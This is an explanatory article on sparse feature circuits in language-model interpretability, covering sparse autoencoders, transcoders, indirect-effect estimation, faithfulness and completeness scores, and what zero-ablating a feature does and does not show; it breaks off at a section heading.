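# Sparse feature circuits: what causal interventions on a model's internal features can and cannot establish

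## What features, circuits and interventions are

A sparse feature circuit is a graph that explains one behaviour of a neural network. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that a separate learning procedure has found. Its edges show which features influence which others. A feature belongs in the graph because changing it changes the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced these graphs with a small language model, Pythia-70M, and a simple behaviour, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe what happens inside a trained network in terms a person can follow.

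The basic test of such a circuit is to switch off a feature, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes. If it does not, the feature may be unimportant, or the network may depend on something for which the tool never found the right feature, in which case the researcher switched off the wrong thing.

When deleting a feature has no effect, the result partly reflects the dictionary it came from, which is the full set of features learned for one or more places in a model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that each respond to a single word and its variants. The deletion lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, but the amount of damage depended on the dictionary. They report that, on the same base model, deleting a feature from one family of dictionaries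 could destroy the model's prediction of the word, while after deleting a feature from another family, the prediction recovered almost at once. With a family called LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96–98% of the time.

### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feedforward layer) works on each token position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

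vector after layer i = vector after layer i−1 + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back through another. After the last layer, a final linear map, the unembedding, produces the logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts logits into probabilities so that the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A logit difference of 4.0 therefore means the model gives one token about 55 times the probability of the other.

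Many neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. This makes neurons hard to use as the units of an explanation, though they look like the obvious choice. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. This works when the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

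*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest possible case of superposition, in which one number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on/off features. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when both are off. If each is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs when p is 1%. A neuron that holds h is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to both features, but it loses almost no information when the features are rarely on. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, because a network can also keep two features on perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues show that if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron still responds to both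 features.

The case against neurons has weakened somewhat. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the subject–verb task with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found circuits of neurons about as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features. The neuron circuits needed around 200 neurons for near-perfect scores. Much of the gain came from measuring neurons inside the MLP, before its final linear map mixes them. Earlier comparisons had measured after that map.

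### Dictionaries: rewriting a state or imitating a computation

The more common response to polysemantic neurons is to learn a better set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Take the activation x at one site, that is, at one layer, component and token position. The SAE gives the decomposition

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

in which

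- vᵢ is feature i, a direction of length 1 that stays the same for every input;
- fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, a number that expresses how strongly the feature is present in this particular x, and which is zero for most features on most inputs;
- b is a constant vector, the bias;
- ε(x) is the error term, whatever remains of x after subtracting everything else.

The training objective penalises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. It also penalises large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionaries of Marks and colleagues had 64 times as many features as x had dimensions. The error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x, because a limited set of features, with only a few active at once, cannot reconstruct every x exactly.

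Because ε(x) is by definition the remainder, the equation holds exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this with Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, and SAEs of about 16,000 features per layer, of which roughly a hundred are active at a time. The model gives the same outputs with the SAEs spliced in as without them when the error is computed on the original input and held fixed. This is not evidence that the features are good, because a worthless dictionary also satisfies the equation, with nearly all of x in the error term. For this reason, Marks and colleagues keep the error terms in the circuit as separate nodes, so a reader can see how much of a behaviour passes through them.

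A transcoder looks almost identical on paper, but its target is different. An SAE takes in x and has to return x. A transcoder takes in the input of an MLP and has to return the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the feature activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises the squared distance between TC(x) and MLP(x) plus a penalty on z. The SAE describes a state of the model. The transcoder stands in for a step of its computation. The advantage for circuits is that a link between two SAE features on either side of an MLP runs through a great many neurons and changes with the input. Between two transcoder features, the direct link is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that is the same for every input. The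 price is some flexibility: *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) notes that an SAE can work directly on the residual stream, while a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate.

The two tasks also lead to different dictionaries. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders in a controlled experiment on an MLP whose true features were known. The SAE could have learned the correct dictionary, but the transcoder scored better on every metric in every configuration. An SAE only has to find some sparse code for its input vector, whereas a transcoder must also learn which inputs activate each feature.

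Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When their largest dictionary replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. Adding the errors back makes the match exact on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that the replacement may still reach the same output by a different mechanism, so they check its features by altering them in the original model.

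A transcoder may find fewer new features than its size suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that nearly half of the active features in late layers closely matched a single neuron. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but the neuron was polysemantic over its full range of activations.

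### Observing and intervening

Training either kind of dictionary uses only recorded activations and ignores how any single feature affects the final output. For this reason, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) class SAEs as correlational in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Many methods for picking a feature out of a dictionary are also correlational. They run many prompts and look for features that are active when the behaviour occurs.

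*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, a model declining a request, to show how little can be concluded from an activation that predicts a behaviour. If an activation predicts refusal, it follows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, because something earlier in the model may cause both the activation and the refusal. An intervention can test whether the activation itself affects refusal. It sets one node to a chosen value, leaves everything before the node unchanged, and recomputes everything after it. If refusals become more or less frequent, the node has a causal effect on refusal, at least for the prompts and the edit in the experiment.

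Observational and interventional evidence can differ widely. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An observational score had selected 39 features for the task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit changed the activation four times as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. In their aggregate results, among single-feature ablations that had any effect, a linear predictor fitted to observed activations got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than random guessing.

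Correlations between activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of every edit, because natural prompts vary a model's activations along some directions and not others. If we add to the function from activations to outputs a term that is zero on every activation that occurs but slopes along a direction in which none of them vary, every correlation stays the same, but an edit along that direction can now have any effect. Guo and colleagues prove a precise version of this for edits that leave the range of observed variation. In their evaluation sets, nearly all of a typical edit fell outside that range, which is not very surprising with at most eleven prompts per set. More data of the same kind need not reveal the effect of such an edit, but running the edit does.

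### The indirect effect

The standard measure of an intervention is the indirect effect, a concept from statistics. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin for them, the aspirin may also affect their health. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is an indirect effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. To study gender bias, they would run a prompt such as "The nurse said that" while giving one neuron the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measure how the relative probabilities of "he" and "she" changed. Such effects are easier to measure in networks than in patients, because a researcher can run the same input with and without the intervention, while each patient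 either took the drug or did not.

Marks and colleagues apply the measure to features. Let m be the metric, the number that measures the behaviour, and let a be a node, either a feature activation or an error term. Given two inputs, x_clean and x_patch, the indirect effect is

IE(m; a; x_clean, x_patch) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The calculation takes three runs. The first processes x_clean and records m. The second processes x_patch and records a_patch, the node's value on that input. The third processes x_clean again with the node set to a_patch, which is the operation "do" denotes, and recomputes everything downstream. In the paper's example, x_clean is "The teacher", x_patch is "The teachers", and m is log P("are") − log P("is"). If moving one feature's activation from the plural run into the singular run raises m, that feature carries some of the information that the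 subject is plural.

Often there is no natural second input. The node then goes to zero instead:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

With this order of subtraction, a negative value means that the node was supporting the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same experiment gives a positive value, and comparing results across papers requires checking which convention each one uses. Running the model separately for every node is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers estimate most indirect effects from gradients, a shortcut known as attribution patching.

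### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has to continue "The teachers", and the metric m is its logit for "are" minus its logit for "is", which comes to 4.0. Suppose also that m depends linearly on the activation x at a single site, so that m = u · x for some fixed vector u. This is nearly true at the very end of the residual stream, where only a rescaling step and the unembedding remain. Earlier sites are followed by more layers, which may not behave linearly. The dictionary decomposes x into two active features, an error term, and a bias that contributes nothing to m.

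| Node | Activation | Contribution per unit of activation | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error term | none | none | 1.8 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Setting feature 1 to zero lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.0, so its indirect effect is 2.0 − 4.0 = −2.0. The same calculation gives −0.2 for feature 2. The error term, a vector with no activation or label, accounts for the remaining 1.8, or 45% of the logit difference. If part of that 1.8 comes from something the model represents and uses, we can't identify it by experimenting on features 1 and 2 alone.

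## How a sparse feature circuit is found and scored

The running example has three nodes, so a researcher could test each one by changing it and rerunning the model. At full scale this takes too long. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts 425,984 features in Gemma-2-2B with a single dictionary per layer, and a feature can appear in a circuit once for every token of the prompt. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate each node's effect with the gradient shortcut, keep the nodes with the largest estimated effects, and measure how much of the behaviour these nodes reproduce on their own.

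### Building the graph

The method needs a model, a dictionary for each component of interest, a set of prompts and a metric m. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. For Gemma-2-2B they used Gemma Scope, a public collection. The procedure has five steps:

1. Insert the dictionaries. At each site, rewrite x as Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x). The model's output stays the same, but every feature activation and every error term is now a node that the researcher can change separately.
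2. Run the model on the prompts and store the value of every node.
3. Work backwards from m (a backward pass) to get the gradient of m with respect to every node, meaning how fast m changes per unit of change in that node.
4. Multiply each gradient by the change that the intervention would make to the node. Average this estimated indirect effect over the prompts, and keep the node if the average exceeds a threshold T_N in absolute value.
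5. Estimate the effect that passes along each edge between the remaining nodes, and keep the edges above a second threshold, T_E.

Step 1 needs some care with the error term, which is x minus the reconstruction. Suppose the software differentiates through that subtraction. Raising a feature's activation by one unit then adds vᵢ to the reconstruction and takes vᵢ away from the error term, so x stays where it was and every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error term as a constant when they differentiate. The gradient for feature i becomes

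∂m/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓm · vᵢ

so a feature scores highly if m is sensitive to its direction and its activation changes a lot.

Because step 4 uses absolute values, a circuit also contains nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer. If all the prompts follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. Otherwise, Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging across prompts, so the feature appears only once. Either way, the averaging comes before the threshold, so a feature that helps on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the other half can drop out of the circuit.

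### Estimating an effect from a gradient

The simplest estimate is attribution patching:

ÎE_atp = ∇ₐm |₍ₐ ₌ ₐ_clean₎ · (a_patch − a_clean)

Attribution patching estimates how much the metric m would change if a node took a new value. It takes the slope of m at the node's current value and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the new value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every node at once.

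In the running example, the assumption holds. Feature 1 has an activation of 4 and contributes 0.5 per unit, so the estimate for setting it to zero is 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2.0, which is also the true effect. Suppose instead that its contribution rises by 1 per unit up to an activation of 2 and then stays flat. Setting the feature to zero still lowers the logit difference by 2.0, which is half of its value. But the slope at the current activation of 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as zero.

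A second estimate, based on integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two values:

ÎE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm |₍ₐ ₌ α·a_clean + (1−α)·a_patch₎ · (a_patch − a_clean)

with N = 10 and α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N. In the example with the flat stretch, the ten points are activations of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is −2.0 again. The price is computing time. Nodes that do not depend on one another can share a run, but a node and anything downstream of it cannot, so the cost grows with N and with the depth of the network.

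Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact indirect effects on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used this method to find their circuits. They do not explain why attribution patching did worse in these places. One plausible reason is that a change in an early layer passes through almost the whole network before it reaches m, so the slope has more chances to change.

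Edges use the same kind of approximation. For an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d, the estimate is in most cases

ÎE(u→d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

which multiplies how much u changes by how much d changes per unit of u and by how much m changes per unit of d. If u falls by 4, d moves by 0.5 per unit of u, and m moves by 0.6 per unit of d, the edge scores −1.2. Edges from one layer's residual stream to the next need a correction, because part of the effect travels through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Marks and colleagues subtract that part, since other edges already account for it.

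### Pairs of prompts and single prompts

For a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the change in a node is the difference between its values on the two, so a node with the same value on both scores exactly zero. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had a nonzero score, or 2.5–7.3% of the total.

Prompt pairs therefore identify only the nodes that carry information that differs between the prompts. A feature that represents "a verb comes next" might be essential for producing "are", but it would score zero because it would be just as active after "The teacher". It probably wouldn't change the metric either, because it raises the logits of "is" and "are" together and leaves their difference the same.

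Where no natural pair exists, Marks and colleagues use single prompts and replace a_patch with zero in both formulas. They did this for a classifier from which they wanted to remove gender information, and for thousands of behaviours found by automatically clustering text. For the clusters, the metric was the loss −log P(correct next token). Zeroing a helpful node raises this loss, so a useful feature's effect has the opposite sign from the one in the running example. In one cluster, Pythia-70M correctly predicts the word "to". The circuit for this cluster contains two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "asked to", and another for cases where an object comes in between, as in "direct the user to". Marks and colleagues call evaluating these automatic circuits an open problem.

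Zeroing also includes nodes that prompt pairs exclude, such as those the model needs for almost any text, so single-prompt circuits are broader and less specific to the behaviour.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The thresholds produce a circuit of any size one likes, so something has to measure whether it is any good. Let m(M) be the average metric of the full model. Let m(C) be the average when every node outside the circuit C takes its mean value over the dataset, and let m(∅) be the average when all nodes do. Then

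faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The baseline m(∅) represents a model with information about the task in general but none about the particular prompt. If m(M) = 4.0, m(∅) = 0.5 and m(C) = 3.3, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

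The name "completeness" is a little misleading, because the ideal value is 0. If ablating the circuit's nodes lowers the metric to 0.85, completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1, and the rest of the model can do very little of the task alone. Faithfulness and completeness are both necessary because a model could have two copies of a mechanism. A circuit containing only one copy could have a perfect faithfulness of 1, but the other copy would maintain the behaviour without the circuit.

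Neither number has to lie between 0 and 1. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the ablated nodes were making the correct answer less likely, and it falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the baseline.

Marks and colleagues apply these measures only to the last two-thirds of a circuit, because the early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences use different words from the sentences that produced the circuit. Their faithfulness scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the early part of a circuit is right.

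### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence:

- simple agreement ("The parents" … "are");
- agreement inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers" … "like");
- agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like" … "does");
- agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars" … "have").

For comparison, they also built circuits from neurons with the same procedure.

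| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature circuit: nodes for most of the performance | 100 or fewer | about 500 |
| Neuron circuit: neurons for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Circuit labelled by hand: nodes | 86 | 223 |
| Circuit labelled by hand: faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The comparison between the first two rows gives feature circuits an unfair advantage, because they may include error nodes. A neuron is one number, while an error node is a whole vector that can carry anything the dictionary failed to capture. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Much of the faithfulness therefore depends on information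 in the residual stream that the features don't capture.

The completeness results are stronger evidence for the features. Ablating only a few of the circuit's feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place, so the error terms were not enough to do the task without those features. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

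The neuron figures in the table are no longer a fair measure of what neurons can do. Arora and colleagues needed only roughly 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B after making two changes. First, they measured neurons before the MLP's final linear map, which made circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring after it. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that coordinates of the output lack. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which swaps each nonlinear step for a linear one that agrees with it on the given prompt and then takes a single gradient. In their tests, RelP used one backward pass instead of ten and did better in nearly all settings, though it did not help with SAEs on the residual stream. Circuit size is therefore a weak argument for using features instead of neurons. The better argument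 is that people find features easier to interpret. On a scale of 0 to 100, machine learning researchers gave the features in the agreement circuit an average interpretability score of 62, against 30 for the corresponding neurons.

The hand-labelled circuits deal with sentences that begin like "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girl", not "teacher". In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues describe two pathways, both starting with features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these features directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help move the information to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85% of its features with this one. Gemma-2-2B does something similar, but it also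 has features that track a noun's grammatical number and stay active until the end of its phrase.

This account covers about a fifth of the performance. Marks and colleagues set the threshold high to keep the number of nodes small enough to label. The resulting faithfulness of 0.21 with 86 nodes is compatible with the claim that 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour, because that claim is about the average over all four kinds of sentence, and a single kind can fall well below it. A circuit small enough to read may not be the one that reproduces the behaviour, so it's worth checking which one an explanation refers to.

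### Larger models

Using a separate dictionary for every component of every layer takes a lot of compute in large models. A model with 80 layers, such as Llama-70B, would need 240 dictionaries. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, uses only four, spaced about ten layers apart in the residual stream. Its justification is that all the information later layers receive about the prompt has to pass through the residual stream at each of these points.

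The interim report also replaces the thresholds with a learned mask, a list that marks every feature as in or out of the circuit. Thresholding selects each node separately, without testing whether the selected nodes work together. The mask is instead optimised as a whole until the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's. Learned masks gave higher faithfulness than integrated gradients for the same number of features on every task in the report. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features and no error nodes. The two methods were about equal on completeness, with integrated gradients sometimes slightly ahead.

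Leaving out the error nodes also avoids favoring worse dictionaries. When a dictionary gets worse, more of the activation ends up in the error term, and a single error node then replaces many features. The circuit gets smaller at the same faithfulness, so the worse dictionary looks better by the usual measure. Conversely, Marks and colleagues observed that circuits from better SAEs sent a smaller share of the total effect through error nodes. We therefore learn little from a circuit's size unless we also know that share.

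The circuit for one task helped predict a mistake. Gemma 9B had to say what Python prints when someone looks up a name in a dictionary, a table that pairs names, called keys, with values. If the name is not a key, the correct answer is an error message that begins with "Traceback". The circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, wherever the repetition occurs. This suggested that the model might answer incorrectly if the name appeared in the dictionary only as a value, because the word would be repeated but the lookup would fail. On such a prompt, the model gave the first digit of a number a probability of 66% and "Traceback" only 8%.

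Because the dictionaries are placed at only four depths, the circuit shows which information the model needs at those depths but not how or where the model computed it between them. The circuit also gains features when the model only carries information forward, because a name that matters at the end needs a feature in every dictionary along the way.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used a different method to find circuits in larger models, up to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They call their circuits attribution graphs. Each graph describes one prompt, whereas Marks and colleagues usually average a circuit over a dataset.

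To build one, they replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features and add the error terms for that prompt. They also freeze two things at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from the others, and the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors. After that, the only nonlinear steps left are the ones that decide whether each feature is active. The direct effect of a source node s on a target feature t is then simply

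A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from one to the other. The incoming edges of a feature sum to its input before the activation threshold. If a feature receives 3.0 from another feature, 1.5 from a token and −0.5 from an error node, its input is 3.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.0.

These edges are computed exactly, whereas Marks and colleagues estimate theirs from gradients. But the edges are exact only for the replacement model, so each graph remains a hypothesis until someone tests it in the original model.

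Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for outputting the word's first letter, and these lead to a feature for outputting "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out.

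Error nodes in these graphs have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node ends there. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders of the same total size. They also report a "completeness score", which is unrelated to completeness as defined above. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error nodes, and higher is better.

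A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by tracing influence back from the output along all direct and indirect paths, then dropping the nodes that contribute least. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

### Nominating a feature and testing it

All these scores are ways of screening features. A high score is a reason to test a feature by changing it in the original model and measuring m. How far one can trust a score as a guide to which features to test depends on what was used to compute it.

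Activation statistics are a poor guide to which features affect a model's output, as a small example from Guo and colleagues shows. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, so it scores as high as the second on any measure of correlation, but editing it alone doesn't change the output. A gradient distinguishes the two because it measures the output's sensitivity to each activation separately. Features in a large dictionary often overlap in this way, for instance when several represent parts of the same concept.

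Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes, which are linear predictors fitted to activations, on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE for each model. They set single features to zero and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient was right in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe was right in 17–35%.

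The probe's result is partly due to reading features only at the last token of the prompt. For a feature that was active only at earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted this as a wrong sign. They also tried probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens. These rarely missed features in this way, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16–54% of features.

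The gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect more reliably than its size. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. The experiment tested one layer per model, so it can't show whether the estimates are accurate in the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found them too small.

The estimates also get worse as the edit gets larger. Guo and colleagues added multiples of a feature's direction to the activation and found the feature with the largest effect per unit in each of 28 combinations of model and task. For small edits, ranking by the gradient put this feature first in all 28, while ranking by the observational statistic that had selected the candidates did so in 4, about the same as random choice. When the edit was five times the feature's highest observed activation,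 ranking by the gradient put the correct feature first in 5, and the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 65–74% of the selected features.

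## What setting a feature to zero tests

A high score makes a feature a candidate, and the usual way to test it is zero-ablation, which means setting the feature's activation to zero, running the rest of the model and measuring how much the metric changes. The result depends on what happens to the error term and on the choice of zero over other possible replacement values.

### The edit

Take the decomposition x = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) vⱼ + b + ε(x). Setting fᵢ to zero and leaving every other term alone gives

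x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

The edit needs only the feature's activation and direction, and the model continues from x′. To ablate several features at once, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the sum of their contributions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes the same edit as encoding the activation, zeroing the selected features, decoding the rest, and adding back the original reconstruction error. Both methods give the same x′. With a transcoder, the subtraction applies to the MLP's output, because its features write there.

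In the running example, zeroing feature 1 reduces the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.0, and the error term contributes 1.8 of the remaining 2.0.

The procedure has to add back the error computed before the edit. If the software recomputes the error after the edit, the new error includes the deleted feature's contribution, so the logit difference stays at 4.0 and every feature appears to have no effect. Similarly, every gradient is zero when the software differentiates through the error term.

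Some experiments leave the error out and run the model on the reconstruction alone. The baseline then moves before anyone has ablated anything:

| | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference before the ablation | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Logit difference after zeroing feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Change | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Share of the baseline lost | 50% | 91% |

The change is the same in both columns because the example is linear. In a real model, later layers may respond differently to the reconstruction than to x, so the two changes can differ. Comparing the 0.2 with the intact model's 4.0 would be a worse mistake, because 1.8 of the resulting 3.8 drop comes from the missing error term.

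Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the reconstruction error out of both the ablated run and the baseline. They define a feature's importance as the rise in the model's loss when they zero the feature in the reconstruction, compared with the loss on the full reconstruction. This measures how much a model running on reconstructions depends on the feature. Keeping the error in both runs measures how much the original model, the one people use, depends on it.

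### What the result refers to

Zero-ablation tests whether a feature's contribution matters at the chosen inputs and positions, given the rest of the model. This is a narrower question than whether the model relies on the concept the feature represents.

Setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution to x, so x can still have a component along the feature's direction. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0) with an activation of 4, and feature B points along (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5. Together they make x = (7, 4). Zeroing feature A leaves (3, 4), which still has a component of 3 along A's direction that comes from feature B. Later layers that read from this direction are still affected by that component. Deleting the whole direction would give (0, 4), but this would also remove part of feature B's contribution.

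The choice of token positions also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablates features only at the last position of the prompt, whereas Guo and colleagues ablate them at every position except the first. In "The secretaries near the cars", a feature that detects plural subjects might be active only at "secretaries". Ablating it at "cars" would then change nothing, even though the model had used the feature three words earlier and already copied its information forward.

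Zeroing an activation also removes all the information it carries, including information the researcher isn't studying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations represent the landmark, but also that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a location. Losing any of this information can impair the model's output. Replacing the activations with ones from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest. The problem is smaller for a single feature, which should carry less information than a whole layer, but how much smaller depends on how specific the feature is.

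"Given everything else" refers to the values that other nodes have at the time of the edit. Everything after the edit is recomputed and can change a lot. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studied TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the others to zero. Across five public pairs of dictionaries, zeroing one upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 74–89% of cases. When the active set changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in downstream activations. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU activation can rise gradually from zero, without a TopK cutoff. An edge score that holds the original set of active features fixed therefore misses much of the change in a TopK dictionary.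 The total effect on the original model's output is unaffected, because the original model has no such cutoff.

Part of an effect can also come through the normalisation steps, which rescale x according to its length. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed a direction in Gemma-2-2B that has little direct influence on which token the model predicts. This changed the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens, far more than removing randomly chosen features did. The change was much smaller when they froze the rescaling factor. The direction apparently affects the output largely by changing the length of x, and so how much normalisation rescales everything else in x.

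### Features that are off

If a feature is off on an input, then fᵢ(x) = 0 and the edit is x′ = x − 0 · vᵢ = x, which changes nothing. The model produces the same output, so the feature's effect on that input is exactly zero, however strongly the model would respond if the feature were on.

Suppose the dictionary in the running example has a third feature, for singular subjects, which contributes −0.6 per unit to the logit difference. It is off after "The teachers", so zeroing it there does nothing. After "The teacher", where its activation might be 3, zeroing it would raise the logit difference by 1.8. The lack of effect on the plural prompt shows only that the feature was off there, which we could have seen from its activation without an ablation. A feature can also matter because something else in the model keeps it off, and detecting this requires a different intervention.

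The same rule applies at each position in a prompt. Guo and colleagues write the edit as a sum over positions, each weighted by the feature's activation there, so positions where the feature is off add nothing.

Zeroing a feature that is already off should not change the output, so off features are useful for testing the ablation code. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the code has changed something else. The most likely cause is a dropped error term, which in the running example would lower the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.2 even if the researcher had ablated nothing.

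### Why zero suits a sparse feature better than an attention head

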